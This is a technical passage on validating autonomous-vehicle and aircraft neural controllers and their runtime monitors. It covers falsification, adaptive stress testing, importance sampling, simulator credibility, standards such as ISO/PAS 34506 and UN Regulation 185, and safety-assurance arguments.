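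In simulations with valid certificates and 400 steps per run, the method raised a false alarm in at most 0.9 per cent of runs from any starting state tested, below the 5 per cent limit. Engineers can lower the threshold early in a run to get faster warnings, but this weakens the guarantee. One such setting raised the limit from 5 to 13.6 per cent.

The limit applies to each run separately, so 1,000 runs could still produce 50 false alarms on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm in all 1,000 runs below 5 per cent, the engineer could allow each run 0.005 per cent. The monitor would then raise an alarm only when M reached 20,000, so it would miss more real problems or detect them later.

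The guarantee also defines "false alarm" more narrowly than a vehicle tester needs. An alarm raised when the certificate is invalid doesn't count as false, even if the run would have ended safely without intervention. In one simulated system, a change in conditions made the certificate invalid, and the monitor alarmed in 47 per cent of a million runs. None of those runs became unsafe, even without an intervention. The monitor had correctly detected that the certificate no longer held, but every stop would have been unnecessary.

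Cao and colleagues also tested what happened when a simulated robot arm stopped at each alarm. They planted faults in 180 runs, and the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of them without the monitor but in only 19 with it. Some of the remaining exits took fewer than 40 steps, too fast for the evidence to build up. The share of tasks completed fell only from 6.7 to 5.6 per cent, but the faults had already made most tasks impossible. The stops prevented harm, but these faulty runs give little idea of how much useful work the monitor would interrupt under a sound controller.

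### Alarms scored on recordings

Some monitors have never been used to intervene. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) studied Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that writes a short explanation before it plans a path. Their monitors use a second AI model to check whether the path matches the explanation. For example, if the explanation describes a lane change but the path stays in the lane, the monitor should raise an alarm.

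In a sample of 100 plans with reliable explanations, the most accurate version raised an alarm on 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones. At ten plans a second, that false-alarm rate would mean false alarms on about 7,000 plans an hour. The sample deliberately covered a wide variety of situations, so the rate in ordinary driving could be very different.

Yu and colleagues tested the monitors on recorded plans, so the alarms could not influence the car. People had already judged whether each path was unsafe. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether acting on an alarm would make driving safer. The car replaces its plan every tenth of a second, so it might correct a dangerous path before following much of it. Braking could also be the wrong response to some of the unsafe paths. The plans came from a closed-loop simulator, so a tester could return the simulator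 to each state that raised an alarm and compare the outcomes with and without a fallback.

The team tested whether it helps to wait for two alarms in a row. With one of the AI models, this raised the share of alarms that pointed to a real mismatch from 58 to 88 per cent, but lowered the share of mismatches the monitor found from 88 to 60 per cent. Waiting for one more plan adds only a tenth of a second, which is small compared with the time some of the monitors need to produce a result.

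One version typically took 3.75 seconds per plan, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 104 m. Another took about 30 seconds. A scoring method that ignores this delay would credit both with warnings that arrive too late to use. A third version took a tenth of a second and caught the same number of unsafe paths, but it raised false alarms on 38 of the 91 safe paths.

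## Finding rare failures and estimating their rate

Test runs that are good for finding failures are usually bad for estimating how often they occur, and vice versa. To find failures, a tester should concentrate on the most dangerous parts of the ODD, but the failure rate there is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary driving. To estimate that rate, the tester needs runs that represent ordinary driving, or a way to correct for runs that don't.

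Searching for failures and estimating their rate can give very different numbers for the same vehicle. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial planner for self-driving lorries as another vehicle cut in ahead. The planner uses rules and optimisation instead of a learned model, but the tests treat it as a black box and could also be applied to a neural network. At each step, the team added an error to the other vehicle's position as the lorry perceived it. With random errors, the lorry had no collisions in 2,000 runs. When a search algorithm chose the errors, the lorry collided in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs, a figure that measures how well the search worked, not how often the lorry would crash.

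### The falsification loop

Falsification is a search for a run that violates a requirement. It repeats four steps:

1. Propose values for the scenario's parameters.
2. Simulate the run.
3. Score how close it came to violating the requirement.
4. Use the scores so far to propose the next values.

Unlike a pass or fail result, the score gives the search a direction. Suppose a taxiing aircraft must stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. A run with a largest deviation of 0.4 m has a margin of 1.1 m, and one with a largest deviation of 1.3 m has a margin of 0.2 m. Both pass, but the search should next try values close to those of the second run. This margin is called the robustness of the run and is negative when the run fails.

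A badly chosen score can lead the search away from failures. If the score is the smallest gap between two cars, the search may keep selecting scenarios where cars pass safely in neighbouring lanes, since they are often only a metre apart.

### VerifAI and Scenic on Boeing's taxiing network

Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, a falsification toolkit, and Scenic, a language for describing scenarios. A Scenic program gives each parameter a range or a probability distribution. In their program, the time ranged from 6:00 to 18:00, and the aircraft could be up to 8 m from the centreline, up to 30 degrees off course and anywhere along 2,000 m of runway. Scenic can also link parameters, so the program allowed rain only with suitable clouds. VerifAI picked the values, ran each scenario in the X-Plane flight simulator and calculated the robustness.

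Because the aircraft could start far from the centreline, the team relaxed Boeing's requirement. The aircraft had ten seconds to get within 1.5 m of the line and then had to stay there. The network performed poorly enough that random sampling found many failures. Only 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 runs met the relaxed requirement, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

The team then plotted the scores against each parameter to look for causes. The aircraft veered off the runway about 1,450 m along, where another runway crosses it and interrupts the markings. The network also did badly in dim early-morning light. The afternoon results were harder to explain, because at 14:00 the network did worse under a clear sky than under dark clouds. The team suspected the aircraft's shadow, so they repeated the clear-sky runs with shadows turned off in the simulator, and the afternoon fluctuations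 disappeared. Since only the shadows had changed, this is much stronger evidence of the cause than a correlation with the time of day.

The team also repeated failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every repeated run met the requirement, so the steering formula was sound and the network's errors had caused the failures.

Finally, they retrained the network with the same number of pictures as before.

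| Training pictures | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample from the same program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Sample with extra pictures of the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last network did better at the intersection but worse than the previous two on the rest of the runway. When the number of pictures is fixed, adding examples of one problem leaves fewer pictures for everything else.

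### Adaptive stress testing

A falsification search may find failures that would practically never happen, such as a crash that requires a 20 m sensor error at every step. Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely failure instead. It chooses a disturbance *a* at each step using reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. The reward for each step is log p(a), where p(a) is the assumed probability of that disturbance. A run that ends without a failure receives a large penalty, which grows with how far the run was from failure.

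Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the total reward reflects the probability of the whole sequence. Suppose one crash requires ten disturbances of probability 0.1 each, and another requires two of probability 0.001 each and eight of probability 0.9 each. The total rewards are about −23 and −15, so the second crash scores higher under AST, even though it includes the two rarest disturbances.

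*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* applied adaptive stress testing (AST) to a small taxiing network that had done well in 400 random runs. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was never much more than 1 m from the centreline. When AST could change the brightness of each pixel by up to 3.5 per cent of the full range, it found a sequence of disturbances that pushed the aircraft off the taxiway. The sequence turned the aircraft right and then sharply left, so that it crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. Steering it constantly to the left was not enough. When the team repeated the disturbances from other starting points, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed in a gap.

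That is a useful discovery about the network, but the failure is likely only under the assumed probabilities, which in this study depended only on the largest change to any pixel. A pattern calculated to mislead the network was therefore treated as being as likely as a random pattern of the same strength, although random patterns never moved the aircraft more than 5 m from the centreline.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that AST found several categories of near mid-air collision in a prototype of ACAS X, and that the results became part of the system's certification case.

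A search can find the same failure many times. In the lorry tests by Warner and colleagues, AST tended to settle on similar patterns of error. They also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far and uses it to produce new ones. This method caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied than AST's and much more likely under the assumed errors. In four of the nine, the lorry could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid the collision, so only five count as failures of the planner.

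Testers should group failures by cause before counting them. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios, of which 4 were distinct. The other 48 differed from those 4 only in objects that did not affect the car's driving.

Failures during training can also guide the search. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, trained a braking controller for 15,000 simulated runs on a road with a patch of different grip. Random testing of the trained controller then took about 22,000 runs per failure on average, so a tester who stopped after 15,000 would have had an even chance of finding none. They trained a second network on results from late in the training to predict which starting conditions were risky. Using its predictions, the search took 36 runs per failure.

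### Searching for the monitor's errors

A search that looks only for crashes may keep finding ones the monitor already predicts. To find the monitor's errors, the search must score each scenario by comparing the monitor's output with what happened in a baseline run. A run is interesting if it ends in a crash while the monitor reports low risk, or ends safely while the monitor reports high risk.

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, used VerifAI to build and check a monitor for a taxiing network. They trained it on 500 simulated runs, using the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised alarms mostly on clear afternoons, when the shadow was a problem. But with the monitor attached, the simulated aircraft still often left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where long skid marks covered the centreline. The monitor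 had no information about skid marks. A second version did, and handed control to a simulated human driver after the aircraft had spent ten time steps on them.

Fremont and colleagues originally included a tyre mark in their tests but removed it because it had almost no effect. A single mark may well be harmless even if a long stretch of them is not, and the two teams may have used different networks. Still, no search could have found this failure after they removed the parameter.

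### EvoEye

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) automated the search for both kinds of error. They tested Baidu's Apollo driving system, which has separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, in the CARLA simulator. Their monitor is a small neural network that reads signals from all four modules over the last ten frames and scores the risk of a collision in the next three seconds from 0 to 1.

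The search covered two scenarios. In the first, which has 20 adjustable parameters, the car drives on a motorway among six other vehicles that may cut in or brake suddenly. In the second, which has 10, the car crosses a junction while five other vehicles turn or cross.

For each run, EvoEye calculates the monitor's average error:

f = (1/n) Σ |sᵢ − yᵢ|

Here sᵢ is the risk score in frame i, and yᵢ is 1 if a collision follows within three seconds and 0 otherwise. Misses and false alarms both raise f.

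To create a new scenario, EvoEye picks an earlier one at random. It then either changes the parameters slightly or draws a new set from their full ranges. A small change is more likely if the monitor made large or very uneven errors in similar scenarios, and less likely if the search has already tried many of them. The probability of a small change stays between 15 and 85 per cent, so the search keeps exploring both nearby and distant scenarios. After every ten runs, EvoEye retrains the monitor on all the data and recalculates the errors.

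The score underweights missed collisions because a collision affects only the last three seconds of labels. In the motorway test set, a run averaged about 550 frames, and about 59 frames before each collision counted as unsafe. A monitor that missed a collision but was otherwise perfect would therefore have an average error of only about 0.1 in a typical run. A safe run with a constant risk score of 0.2 would have about twice that error, so the search would rank it higher, even if 0.2 were too low to trigger an alarm.

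Cheng and colleagues gave each search method 50 new runs and tested the retrained monitors on a separate, randomly sampled set. The table shows recall, the share of unsafe frames that the monitor flagged, with the threshold set so that it also flagged 5 per cent of safe frames. At this simulator's frame rate, that is about one wrongly flagged frame per second.

| Data used to train the monitor | Motorway | Junction |
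|---|---|---|
| Initial data only | 47.0% | 76.3% |
| Plus 50 random runs | 51.2% | 74.5% |
| Plus 50 runs from a search for crashes | 47.0% | 76.8% |
| Plus 50 runs from EvoEye's search | 53.9% | 77.6% |

EvoEye had the highest recall in both scenarios, but the differences are small. On the motorway, random runs alone produced more than half of the improvement. The initial monitor's recall there also varied by about 8 points across three training attempts, more than the 7 points that EvoEye added.

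On collisions that the initial monitor had missed, EvoEye raised recall from 25.3 to 39.8 per cent on the motorway and from 35.0 to 47.4 per cent at the junction. Part of this gain is automatic, because the team chose these runs for the initial monitor's failures and almost any retrained monitor would do better on them. The comparison with random runs is fairer, and EvoEye still did better, by about 11 percentage points on the motorway and 6 at the junction.

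### What formal analysis adds

Formal analysis can cover a whole range of values at once, whereas each run in a search tests only one set. With Marabou, the user specifies a range for each of the network's inputs and an output that should never occur, and the tool checks whether any input within those ranges produces that output.

The Boeing collision-avoidance network was small enough for this kind of analysis. It has eight numerical inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and outputs a turn of up to 3 degrees per second. Engineers had already flown it in a controlled experiment with two aircraft, but only the analysis revealed the missed turn that Cofer reported, with an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

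In one check, the team tested whether the network could fail to stop the aircraft from getting closer when they were exactly 2,000 m apart, the minimum allowed. The check covered only situations in which an available turn would have stopped the distance from shrinking. The tool found a failure at every angle to the other aircraft that the team tried. Random simulations would rarely reach exactly this distance with the right headings. The network probably rarely encountered these situations in training either, which may be why it had not learned to handle them.

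In another check, changing the network's scaled inputs by just 0.02 switched its output from a strong left turn to a right turn. Sensor noise could therefore make the aircraft swing back and forth.

Marabou accepts only linear relationships between inputs, so the team fixed some angles at sample values, and the guarantee does not cover the angles in between. Separate ranges for each input can also include combinations that cannot occur in flight, which may produce meaningless counterexamples. Liu's *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* proposes describing the ODD with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses a set of points. A convex hull can exclude many of the impossible combinations, and current tools support it directly.

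### How many clean runs are enough

If a controller fails in a share p of runs, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After n clean runs, a tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If the runs last 30 seconds each, like those by Fremont and colleagues, that is 250 hours of simulated taxiing, or about ten days.

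A failure does not make the test worthless, but it increases the number of runs required.

| Failure rate to support | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

The tester must choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs after each failure until the result looks good enough makes the stated confidence too high. If the developer fixes the controller after a failure, the count restarts at zero, since the earlier runs tested a different controller.

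Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, applied the same rule to New York taxis, which had seven fatal or serious crashes in roughly 941 million miles in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an autonomous vehicle's crash rate is no higher would take about 400 million test miles without such a crash. They call such figures optimistic because they assume that the test miles represent real driving and that faults occur independently.

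Repeating almost identical scenarios also violates the assumption of independence. If 30,000 runs consist of 100 tiny variations on each of 300 scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than 300 runs, which support only a failure rate of 1 in 100.

The rule also applies to missed interventions, but it then counts only runs in which the controller fails. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1 per cent of failures, a tester needs 300 failures without a miss. If the controller fails once in 10,000 runs, collecting those failures takes about three million ordinary runs. In practice, most of the failures must come from a search or from planted faults, and the result then applies only to failures of that kind.

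### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets a tester run dangerous scenarios more often than they occur on the road and then correct for it. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe its use in aviation, where estimating a near-collision rate of one in a billion by ordinary sampling would take billions of simulated encounters. The estimated failure rate is

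(1/n) Σ Iᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where Iᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't, p(xᵢ) is the probability of its scenario on the road, and q(xᵢ) is the probability of that scenario in the test suite. The ratio p/q is the weight of the run.

Suppose 40 of 2,000 runs fail, all of them cut-ins, and the suite contains cut-ins 100 times too often. Each failure has a weight of 1/100, so the estimated rate is 40 × 0.01/2,000 = 0.02 per cent. Without the weighting, it would be 2 per cent. The estimate has a margin of error of about 0.006 percentage points from chance alone. Ordinary sampling would need about 200,000 runs to find 40 failures at this rate.

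But the small margin of error is misleading. Suppose cut-ins make up 0.5 per cent of scenarios on the road and half of the suite. The other 1,000 runs then represent 99.5 per cent of driving. None of them failed, but that only shows the failure rate in ordinary driving is below about 0.3 per cent, 15 times the estimate. Importance sampling has given a good estimate of the risk from cut-ins without showing that other driving is safe.

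*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes an alternative called subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a sequence of more common ones. For example, a car might come within 20 m of another in a tenth of runs, within 10 m in a tenth of those, within 3 m in a tenth of those, and collide in a tenth of those. Multiplying the four shares gives a collision rate of one in 10,000. The tester can start each stage from saved states that reached the previous one, and so doesn't have to wait for a very rare event at any stage.

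### How the estimate breaks

The weights are correct only if the assumed road distribution is correct. If cut-ins make up 2 per cent of scenarios instead of the assumed 0.5, every weight should be four times as large, and the failure rate is 0.08 per cent instead of 0.02. More runs cannot correct this error. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) provides a guarantee on the estimate that holds for a limited number of samples, but such guarantees cover only random sampling error.

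Aviation has a good source for these probabilities. According to Katz and colleagues, developers built the encounter models used for ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. A car developer needs similar data on how often other drivers cut in, how closely and at what speed. Warner and colleagues assumed the largest sensor errors a specification would allow instead of measuring real ones. This is useful for finding failures, but even a correctly weighted failure rate would apply to the specification rather than to the lorry's actual sensors.

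The estimate also leaves out any region that the search never visits. Suppose motorcycles cut in during 0.1 per cent of drives and the controller crashes in half of those cases. These crashes add 0.05 percentage points to the true rate, but the estimate omits them if the suite has no motorcycles. Nothing in the result reveals the omission, because the formula has no term for scenarios that the tester never ran.

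Regions with very few runs cause a different problem, because a single failure there can greatly change the estimate. VerifAI can adjust its sampling automatically to favour failures. In about 1,200 runs on a retrained taxiing network, it learned to start 79 per cent of runs between 1,400 and 1,600 m along the runway. Only 10 per cent of runs started there in the original scenario, so a failure in that stretch would have a weight of about 0.13. About 70 per cent of the original runs started in stretches that received only 1 per cent of the new runs, so a failure there would have a weight of about 70. It would change the estimate as much as 500 failures near the intersection would.

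The tester can limit the weights by drawing some runs from the original distribution. If a fifth of the runs come from it, no weight can exceed five. The search becomes slightly less efficient, but one surprising failure can no longer dominate the estimated failure rate.

### Keeping tuning and final tests apart

When a search has found runs where the monitor makes errors, the developer will want to use them to improve it. Those runs can't then be used for its final score, because a monitor retrained on 50 missed failures may detect all 50 and still miss a new one.

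Choosing between versions has a similar effect, even without retraining. Suppose a developer tests 20 monitors on the same 100 unsafe runs, and each has a true detection rate of 80 per cent. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 87 per cent by luck. On a fresh set of runs, that monitor would score about 80 per cent.

A test suite needs at least three separate sets of scenarios: one for finding and fixing errors, one for setting the alarm threshold, and one for the final score. The tester should assign whole families of similar scenarios to one set. If a cut-in at 20 m is in the training data and the same cut-in at 21 m is in the final test, the monitor has practically been trained on the test. The final scenarios should also come from the stated road distribution, or have known weights, because failures found by a search cannot provide a failure rate.

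Testing only the failures that a developer has tried to fix can miss new ones elsewhere. Fremont and colleagues trained one retrained network further on extra pictures of the runway intersection. It then met the requirement in 73 per cent of runs across the whole scenario, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the same number of extra general pictures.

Old failure cases are still worth rerunning after every update, since a later change can bring back a fault that an earlier one fixed. Their results should be scored separately. The final set, like the secret held-out conditions, can be used only once.

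## Whether results in simulation hold outside it

A failure rate measured in simulation applies to the real vehicle only if the simulator reproduces the factors that determine the outcome of each run. These are mostly the images for an image-based monitor, and mostly the brakes and tyres for a fallback. The same simulator can therefore predict crashes well and false alarms badly, or the reverse.

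### Which simulator errors distort which results

Unrealistic simulated images can cause false alarms in an input monitor. Suppose a monitor like SelfOracle uses the earlier threshold of 6.9 times the average reconstruction error, which one real image in 1,000 exceeds in normal driving. If simulated images have twice the average error of real ones because their textures look too flat, about 3 per cent of them exceed the threshold. At three times the average error, 10 per cent do. At one image a second, that increases false alarms from about 4 an hour to 360, even if the controller steers perfectly. A developer who then raises the threshold to prevent these alarms may leave the monitor too insensitive for the road.

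Simulating sensors without noise can make false alarms look rarer than they would be on a real vehicle. Suppose a vehicle spends a minute 0.5 m inside the limit at which its monitor intervenes, and the monitor checks its position ten times a second. With exact positions, the monitor never raises an alarm. If the real position estimate has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.25 m, about 2 per cent of the checks, or roughly 14 in that minute, wrongly place the vehicle beyond the limit.

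Euro NCAP's protocol for virtual crash-avoidance tests allows carmakers to assume perfect perception, although the virtual sensors must have the same position, range and field of view as the real ones. This assumption is reasonable for checking whether a car brakes correctly for a pedestrian it has already detected, but tests that rely on it cannot reveal a perception failure like the one ADAC found with reflective clothing.

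The protocol also permits simplified vehicle dynamics if they include the characteristics relevant to the test. For a monitor, braking is one of these, because it determines the latest moment to intervene. In the earlier taxiing example, an aircraft moving at 10 m/s with a heading error of 5 degrees had to start braking before it was 5.4 m from the centreline, assuming a deceleration of 2 m/s². If the real brakes manage only 1.5 m/s², that limit falls to about 4.7 m. Braking from 5.2 m would then keep the simulated aircraft on the runway, but the real one would stop half a metre beyond the edge. If the simulated brakes are weaker than the real ones, the developer will make the monitor intervene earlier than necessary and interrupt more safe runs.

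Recorded road users who do not react to the simulated car can create crashes or hide them. In Waymo's simulations, a recorded driver ran into the back of a car that slowed. Conversely, if a recorded pedestrian stepped back because the original car sounded its horn, the pedestrian will step back in every replay, even when the controller being tested fails to detect the pedestrian.

Simulations also miss crashes when the simulated drivers are more alert than real ones. Suppose a learned controller pulls out 10 m ahead of a car that is 5 m/s faster. A simulated driver who reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² closes less than 5 m of the gap. A real driver who takes two seconds to react hits the controller's car before braking.

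### Recordings, game engines and reconstructed scenes

Three types of simulation make these errors to different degrees.

| | Replay of recordings | Game-engine simulation | Scenes reconstructed from real drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera pictures | Real | Computer-generated | Rebuilt from real pictures |
| If the controller steers differently | The pictures stay the same | The view changes correctly | The view changes, but is most reliable near the recorded path |
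| Other road users | Repeat what they did | Follow scripts or models | Repeat what they did, unless a model replaces them |
| New weather or objects | Only if someone recorded them | Easy to add | Harder to add convincingly |
| Best use | Counting false alarms on safe drives | Planted faults, interventions and rare conditions | Closed-loop runs in ordinary scenes |

Yu and colleagues studied the Alpamayo driving model in 3D scenes that NVIDIA's NuRec software reconstructed from real drives. The model drove through these scenes in closed loop in a simulator called AlpaSim.

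This method's images are least reliable in the runs that matter most, because a failing controller usually leaves the recorded path. A car that drifts 3 m into the next lane may face surfaces that the original camera never captured. An input monitor might then react to a smeared kerb instead of the danger, and the run would look like a successful detection. Testers can check for this by moving the car just as far from the recorded path where there is plenty of room. If the monitor still alarms, the images are probably the cause.

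Game engines make unfamiliar conditions easy to produce, but their pictures may themselves be unfamiliar to a network trained on real ones. Suppose such a network fails in 1 per cent of real runs in clear weather, 9 per cent of simulated runs in clear weather and 30 per cent of simulated runs in fog. Comparing the first figure with the last would blame fog for the whole increase, although 8 of the 29 points appeared before the tester added any fog. (The figures are invented.)

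Autonomous Vehicle International reports that complex road layouts, traffic behaviour, weather and materials can be hard to recreate in simulation, and that sensor models need to improve. Testers can avoid some of these problems by replacing parts of the simulation with real equipment. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the vehicle's own computer runs the controller while a simulator supplies its inputs. Such a test would be a good way to look for the kind of delay that caused 34 crashes in the SOTER drone tests, where the computer ran the fallback too late. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car or aircraft moves on an empty surface and reacts to simulated traffic, so the tyres and brakes are real but a collision with this traffic does no harm.

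### How to measure agreement

Simulation results should be compared with physical tests of the same scenarios. IAMTS, an international alliance of vehicle-testing organisations, set out a four-step approach to this in *A Comprehensive Approach for the Validation of Virtual Testing Toolchains* (2021). *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (2026) correlated real and simulated tests of driver-assistance features. The long-term aim is to do all approval testing virtually, because physical tests are accurate but slow, costly and hard to extend to many situations.

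Simulated results can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong about which runs end in a collision. If every real stop is 2 m longer than the simulated one, the correlation is perfect, but the real car hits the obstacle in every run that the simulated car finished with less than 2 m to spare. Approval tests use set procedures, so good agreement in them would not show that a simulator predicts false alarms in ordinary traffic or failures in unfamiliar light.

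Matching failure rates can be just as misleading. Suppose a team runs 40 scenarios in a simulator and on a track, with these results (the figures are invented):

| | Crash on the track | No crash on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Crash in simulation** | 3 | 5 |
| **No crash in simulation** | 5 | 27 |

The simulator predicted only three of the eight crashes on the track. The crash rate is 20 per cent both in simulation and on the track, and the outcomes match in 30 of the 40 scenarios, but about 27 would match by chance at these crash rates. A team that used the simulator to find failures would miss most of the real ones and spend time fixing five that do not occur on the track.

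Alarm times in simulation also need to be compared with those in real tests, because a simulator can predict crashes correctly and still get the alarm times wrong. Outcomes can also depend on small effects that a simple model leaves out. In the VISTA flights, for example, the aircraft briefly overshot a g-force command that the filter had kept within limits.

### A standard for qualifying simulators

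ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, a publicly available specification, on 7 October 2026. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it is the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles. It assesses an environment at three levels: performance, development process and use.

A taxiing simulator shows why all three matter. The performance level might cover whether simulated and real stopping distances match. The development process matters because an engineer might later change the brake model without repeating that comparison. Usage matters because a simulator that works well on dry concrete can give wrong results if a tester uses it for ice. (These examples are illustrations, not text from the standard.)

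The scheme covers open-loop tests, such as replaying a recording, and closed-loop tests. It does not cover validating individual models, such as those of a sensor or a vehicle's dynamics, so a developer still needs separate evidence for the brake model. It also does not assess how well the automated vehicle performs, so a simulator can be fully qualified even if the vehicle tested in it is unsafe.

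ISO's draft abstract allowed for extending the scheme to tests with real hardware or a real vehicle in the loop. Highways News says the scheme's principles could also apply to aircraft and ships. Wayve, a self-driving developer that contributed to the standard, wants it extended to cover the latest simulation methods.

### What UN Regulation 185 asks of simulation

The new UN rules for automated driving require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. Regulation 185, still a draft in early December 2026, and GTR 26 both follow this approach.

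London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, reports that the draft of GTR 26 requires manufacturers to document what their simulation tools are suitable for, along with the tools' limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty. Manufacturers must also estimate numerical errors and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The quality of the simulation must be proportionate to the risk, with no fixed level of accuracy, so a rough model may be acceptable for some tests but not for a high-stakes safety decision.

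Stating the uncertainty changes how testers can score individual runs. If the taxiing aircraft's deceleration is 2 m/s², give or take 0.2, the latest point for a halt is between about 5.1 and 5.6 m from the centreline. A simulated halt at 5.3 m might be in time or too late, so the tester should leave it unclassified or test it on a real runway.

London, who works for the simulation software company rFpro, reports that it checked its fog, lighting and cloud models against theoretical data, and its generic camera model against experimental data as well. Agreement with theory is useful, but it does not show that a particular car's camera produces the same picture in real fog.

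Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the rule for combining virtual, track and real-world tests. Assessors must verify that "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" supports the safety case. Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, takes this to mean that a manufacturer must either justify a gap in one kind of test or cover it with another kind.

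A manufacturer might use simulation to try thousands of cut-ins, a track to measure braking on a wet surface, and public roads to count false alarms in ordinary traffic. The manufacturer has to choose and defend the measures and targets for coverage. Assessors also check that the evidence is consistent and relevant, so a large number of simulated cut-ins should not compensate for track tests that contradict them.

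Regulators are still working out how assessors should check the results. A European Commission proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let assessors run confirmatory tests in simulation as long as they are within the tools' scope and capability. Another proposal in the GlobalAutoRegs catalogue would let assessors vary the starting conditions or environment and compare the outcomes with the manufacturer's.

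These variations could expose a controller tuned to a few known scenarios, but not an error in the simulator if the assessor uses the same one, because the simulated brakes would be wrong by the same amount in both sets of runs. At least some of the confirmatory tests must be physical to expose such an error.

In May 2026, a UN workshop discussed using the automated driving regulation as the basis for extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the points that still needed agreement.

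### From test results to a safety argument

Accurate test results alone do not establish that a vehicle is safe. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the rest of the safety argument for a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. The report assumes that the system needs level A, the strictest design assurance level, because a failure could be catastrophic. The FAA sponsored the report, but it is research, not FAA policy.

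The design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each feeds an input filter and a neural network that estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. The flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

The safety argument has to show three properties, which Paul and colleagues call Intent, Correctness and Innocuity. The table adds an example of how a test suite could support each one.

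| Property | What the developer must show | What tests can contribute | What else the argument needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements correctly and completely describe what the system should do | Failures that point to a missing requirement | Agreement on the requirements and the operating conditions |
| Correctness | The system meets its requirements in foreseeable conditions | Results on data kept separate from development | Evidence that the data represent those conditions |
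| Innocuity | Nothing beyond the requirements has an unacceptable effect | Runs with planted faults | A list of possible failures and a requirement that deals with each |

One example requirement shows why tests alone are not enough to establish Intent. It requires the system to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline, but it sets no tolerance and does not mention the distance from the line. A network that put the aircraft 3 m from its true position could pass every test of that requirement. A complete set of requirements would also have to cover distance and accuracy.

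For Correctness, Paul and colleagues want the development and qualification teams to use separate data. They also want the network tested on the qualification data twice, once when it is finished and again after engineers install it on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute. A network can change slightly when engineers convert it for different hardware, so the first test's result may not hold for the installed version.

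The example network was trained on 179,327 pictures and tested on 26,396, all from the X-Plane simulator. Its error score was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions but 15.7 at night. The score combines errors in distance and heading, so it does not show how far the aircraft would stray.

The data are a poor match for the proposed aircraft in two other ways. The simulated camera was on the right wing, so the scores do not directly support the networks that use the nose and left-wing cameras. Software also shrinks each picture before the network receives it, by averaging the brightest pixels in each small area. Reflections from a wet runway at night could change those pixels, so the simulated lights and surfaces would need careful checking against real ones.

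Innocuity is the hardest property to show because engineers cannot trace parts of a neural network to requirements. Paul and colleagues instead list the ways the system could fail and require a countermeasure for each, either in the component or in the system that receives its output. They acknowledge that it is hard to prove mathematically that such a list is complete for a non-deterministic system operating in the real world.

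The list includes a failure caused by the filter working as designed. If it rejects the pictures from all three cameras, the aircraft has no steering estimate from them, which the hazard assessment rates as catastrophic. Suppose the filter on each camera wrongly rejects 1 per cent of good pictures. All three would do so at the same moment one time in a million if their errors were independent, but it could happen almost one time in 100 if low sun affects all three cameras. Testing the filter on one camera cannot show whether the errors are independent.

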